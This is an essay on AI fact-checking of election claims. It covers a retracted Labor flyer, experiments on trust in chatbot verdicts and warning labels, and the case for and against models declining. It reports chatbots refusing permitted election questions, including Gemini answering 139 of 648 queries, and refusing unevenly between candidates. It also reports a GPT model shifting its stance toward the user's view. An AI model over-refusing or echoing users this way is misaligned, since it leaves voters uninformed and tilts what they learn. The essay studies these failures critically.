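### The flyer about a secret GST plan

The Labor flyer that Sherry ruled against in the same week needed different treatment. In it, Senator Alex Gallacher accused "the Libs" of a secret plan to cut the state's share of the GST, a federal sales tax. Sherry objected that the words implied the state Liberals, and Marshall in particular, were part of the plan. Gallacher retracted the claim. The Labor premier, Jay Weatherill, called it a mistake and said the flyer had nothing to do with his team.

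The energy promise rested on a published document, so anyone could check it. The flyer alleged something hidden, and its meaning depended on who "the Libs" were. The federal government, not a state opposition leader, decides how to share the tax among the states, so a good fact-check would distinguish the state Liberals from the federal Liberals. It would report that Gallacher had withdrawn the claim and that Sherry had rejected the suggestion about the state Liberals. It would look separately at the evidence on whether federal Liberals wanted to change the state's share.

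"False" would be a poor label because readers might conclude that no Liberal anywhere was considering a change, which the reported finding did not establish. A better label is "The senator who published this has retracted it", which is short and accurate and does not require the platform to judge anything itself.

A careless refusal could do some harm. A system that replies "I can't comment on the Liberals' secret GST plan" declines to judge the plan but implies that it exists. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* warns about answers of this kind because a user can treat a premise as agreed when the model doesn't challenge it.

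The two cases also show that a rule telling models to decline whenever a claim is contested would reward parties for refusing to retract. Gallacher stopped defending his claim but Marshall didn't, so a model following the rule would have called Labor's flyer misleading and declined to judge the Liberal promise.

### How readers respond to AI fact-checks

Good wording matters only if it changes what people believe. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI verdicts do this, with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw, under each headline, a verdict that ChatGPT 3.5 had given in the early months of public chatbots. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed.

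ChatGPT's verdicts did not improve discernment, which fell by 4.5 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Fact-checks written by a person raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It labelled four of the true headlines false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other 13.

When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points and willingness to share it rose by 10, but this result is fragile because it rests on only two headlines. The comparison with human fact-checks is also lopsided. The researchers wrote the human fact-checks themselves, all of which were correct and included whether the publisher was trustworthy. They also collected the responses to these fact-checks about a year later.

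A more recent experiment, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), used a much better fact-checker. In it, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated their trust again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, could search the web, and opened each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". It was right about 80 to 91 per cent of the time. The table shows the average change in trust in the two studies.

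| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People followed the chatbot whether or not it was right. A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, the opposite of the 2023 result, but in the first study it lowered trust in true headlines even more. Abstaining therefore affects readers' trust, which is a good reason to explain what evidence is missing.

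A rough comparison using the first study's averages suggests that a chatbot's verdicts do more good than harm to trust, relative to saying nothing, if it is right about slightly more than half of the true headlines and about 37 per cent of the false ones. This threshold is low, but it is based on counting every error as equally serious, and a false accusation against a candidate just before a vote is far worse than a wrong figure about last year's budget. Participants also rated the same headline before and after the chat, so some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it.

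He and his colleagues set up one version of the chatbot to lean left and another to lean right, and this made little difference. The brand may matter more. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to verdicts they knew came from Grok, a split that did not appear with Perplexity.

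### Labels, and the posts without them

There is more evidence for warning labels, and it is older. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) summarises 21 experiments that Cameron Martel and David Rand ran with 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 per cent and willingness to share them by 24.6 per cent. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 per cent. These reductions are relative, so if 40 people in 100 would have shared a false headline without a label, about 30 would still share it with one.

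A label's wording affects how much it reduces belief. Blanchar and Norris (2024) cite an earlier experiment in which "disputed" reduced belief less than "rated false" did. Explaining what is wrong with a post also helps. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 36 posts to 1,810 Americans. For misleading posts, a plain flag from experts raised people's ratings of how misleading they were by 7.1 percentage points, and a note explaining the problem raised them by 9.6. People also trusted the notes more than the flags. Plain flags from ordinary users did slightly worse than those from experts, so the notes probably did better because of the explanation, not because of who wrote them. All the notes were real ones that X users with different viewpoints had already rated helpful, and an average note might do less well.

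Labels from an AI system may persuade some people who distrust journalists. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed with posts endorsing statements by President Trump. Across all types of label, engagement with misleading posts fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5 per cent. The AI labels worked best, while those from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. However, the overall reduction was small, and Hegemann did not test Democrats.

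Labels can also make unlabelled posts look more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) reasoned that readers who see warnings on some headlines may conclude that the others have passed a check. In 2017 they asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 of them false. For half of the participants, they marked six of the false headlines "disputed". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187, but the average for false headlines without a warning rose to 0.229. Both changes were small, and the fall was more than three times as large as the rise.

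Their second experiment, in 2019, used a bold "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people what they would share. The stamp cut sharing of the false headlines that carried it from 29.8 to 16.1 per cent, but sharing of unstamped false headlines rose to 36.2 per cent. The researchers had stamped three-quarters of the false headlines, so sharing of false news still fell by nearly nine points on average. If both effects stayed the same size, a platform would have to label about a third of its false posts to avoid increasing the sharing of false news overall. The effects might change at lower coverage, since people who know that a platform checks very little have less reason to trust unlabelled posts.

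The 2019 experiment also suggests a remedy. When the researchers stamped some true headlines "TRUE", the gain for unmarked headlines disappeared and slightly reversed. X cannot use this remedy under its present rules because Community Notes, its system in which users write and rate notes on posts, displays only notes that mark a post as misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's sample, none of which X could show beneath the posts. Only 3.3 per cent of the 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about carried a visible note.

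Labels that confirm campaign claims need as much care as labels that warn about them. Labelling the $302 promise "true" would have been wrong, even though the figure was in the modelling. A label saying only that the modelling contained the figure would have been accurate but would still have misled people.

### What happened when chatbots declined

Google's Gemini is the clearest example of large-scale refusal. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) reports that Gemini answered only 139 of the 648 queries researchers gave it during the 2024 European Parliament elections. It did not even answer "What are elections?" ChatGPT answered every query. In another European study, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Gemini answered only 2 per cent of election prompts. ChatGPT answered most of them, but some answers were wrong. For example, it said that no member state makes voting in European elections compulsory,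 when several do.

A Gemini user avoided that error but learned nothing, while a ChatGPT user in Belgium, where voting is compulsory, might have stayed at home and broken the law. This trade-off is smaller now because models with web search make fewer such mistakes.

Refusals in that period were also uneven. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot refused 20 per cent of prompts about the European election and none about the American presidential election. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), researchers asked 18 models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump on 45 topics. The models refused 35.6 per cent of the questions about negative aspects of Biden's policies and 16.9 per cent of those about Trump's. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that Claude 3 Haiku would estimate how favourably voters saw Trump but would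 not do the same for Kamala Harris. These results show that a model can favour one side by refusing some questions and answering others. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures don't establish that current ones are biased.

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures in six languages and looked for both open refusals and silent omissions. Models typically did one or the other. Counting only refusals would therefore make a model that leaves out awkward facts look more open than it is.

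*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found, in an experiment with about 600 people, that users resented refusals less when the model explained them. How often the model refused made no significant difference overall, though people who strongly prefer definite answers did mind frequent refusals. A review of earlier work in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) similarly reports that users find brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than replies that inform them or point them elsewhere.

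However, annoyance doesn't show what people believe. To learn whether refusing makes people more likely to believe a false claim, researchers would have to show people a claim like the $302 promise, give some of them a refusal, some a fact-check and some nothing, and then ask whether they believe it. They should also record whether people who got a refusal looked for the answer elsewhere, because much of the dispute about refusing depends on that.

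### Should a model decline contested verdicts?

People who want models to decline have a serious argument about scale. A newspaper's mistaken fact-check reaches its own readers, and a rival paper can correct it. One widely used model can repeat the same mistake to millions of people in conversations nobody else sees. Such mistakes are not rare. Forum AI's election test found factual errors in more than a third of answers. Forum AI also judged that 90 per cent of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure combines very different faults, so it is a poor measure of how many verdicts were wrong.

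Judging political claims can also reduce people's trust in a model on other questions. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive when researchers had led them to see it as politically biased. Their general trust in chatbots fell by 0.10. Electoral commissions also worry about losing trust if they judge advertisements. A voter who stops believing a chatbot because of its verdict on a claim about tax may also ignore it when it gives the right deadline for a postal vote.

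Some requests deserve a refusal in any case. In 2026 a Los Angeles voter sent Claude a photo of a ballot and asked who to vote for. Claude at first declined, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Choosing a candidate for a voter is a different task from checking whether a candidate's leaflet is accurate.

The case against declining is that it favours whoever has said the most, even if the model declines to judge every party's claims. By the time someone asked about the $302, the Liberals had put the figure in their plan and in phone calls. A model that declined to answer would have left the voter with only that figure.

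Refusing to judge a political claim helps the side with more reach, whether or not its claims are true. False claims therefore benefit when that side makes them. For example, if an opposition party makes a true accusation and a government with a larger budget denies it, a refusal deprives the opposition of confirmation.

Supporters of refusing to judge claims could reply that voters have other sources, including the commissioner and the press. Voters did have them in the energy case, where newspapers reported the ruling. But people who ask a chatbot are often trying to avoid checking other sources, and some will stop at the first reply.

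The argument about scale supports high standards and visible sources more than it supports refusing to answer. A model that quotes Sherry's letter and shows the subtraction lets the user catch its mistakes. The argument about trust is stronger, but it applies mainly to verdicts that depend on political values, and subtracting $230 from $302 doesn't depend on them. The better policy is to answer the factual part, decline to choose a candidate or a set of values, and abstain where the evidence is insufficient.

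### A response for each kind of claim

| Kind of claim | In a chat | On a public post |
|---|---|---|
| Voting procedure | Fact-check from the official page, or a referral if the local rule is unclear | Label at once with the correct rule |
| Misquotation | Fact-check with the original words | Label with the original words |
| Statistic | Fact-check with the right figure and its date | Label if the error changes the point |
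| Forecast | Fact-check the basis and abstain on the outcome | Label only a false basis |
| Character attack | Report what the evidence establishes, and abstain on the rest | Label only with an official finding or a retraction |
| Value judgement | Give the facts and arguments, and decline to pick a side | No label |

**Voting procedure.** Even the electoral commissions that refuse to judge campaign claims correct false statements about how to vote, so there is little dispute that a model should too. Getting the answer right is harder. American rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out. States United's *AI and Elections* found before the 2026 midterms that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions, although accuracy was improving.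 Someone given the wrong date can miss the vote, and a correction after the polls close comes too late. A model should quote the official page and, if it cannot find the local rule, send the user to the election office. A blanket refusal like Gemini's in 2024 also withholds help with voting procedure, where a good answer is least controversial.

**Misquotation.** Courts and commissioners have handled these claims well because they can compare the quotation with the original statement. The original is often short enough to serve as the label. For Labor's advertisement about Leanne Castley, the label needed only what she had actually said about abortion on request. A model has almost no reason to refuse here, since it is not judging anyone's policy.

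An AI system can correct any wrong statistic in a chat answer, but it should add a public label only when the error matters, which is the commissioner's threshold. The error mattered in the claim about ambulance ramping but not in the one about overspending.

**Forecast.** As with the energy promise, a label should correct any misstatement of what the advertiser's source says, but should not call the forecast itself false. If the advertiser gives no basis for the forecast, the model can point this out and give the range of any independent estimates.

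**Character attack.** A mistake in either direction harms a particular person. A model rarely has as much evidence as the judges had in the Woolas case. It can check the public part of the claim, such as whether a candidate has condemned an extremist group. It should usually abstain on motive and explain why, particularly as the rating "Unverifiable" lowered trust in some true headlines. A platform can label an attack once a court has ruled on it or the speaker has withdrawn it, as Gallacher did.

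**Value judgement.** Models already differ widely in how often they decline these questions. When *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) pressed several for their position on abortion, Claude declined in 92 per cent of its answers, Grok in 85 per cent and a GPT model in 7 per cent. The GPT model's stance on abortion also shifted towards the user's side, by 0.79 points for each step on the audit's scale of user identity. On climate change, where the audit treated one side as accepting the evidence, the shift was 0.01 points. An opinion that changes this much with the user is of little use to a voter, who would be helped more by the votes and speeches behind a phrase such as "soft on crime".
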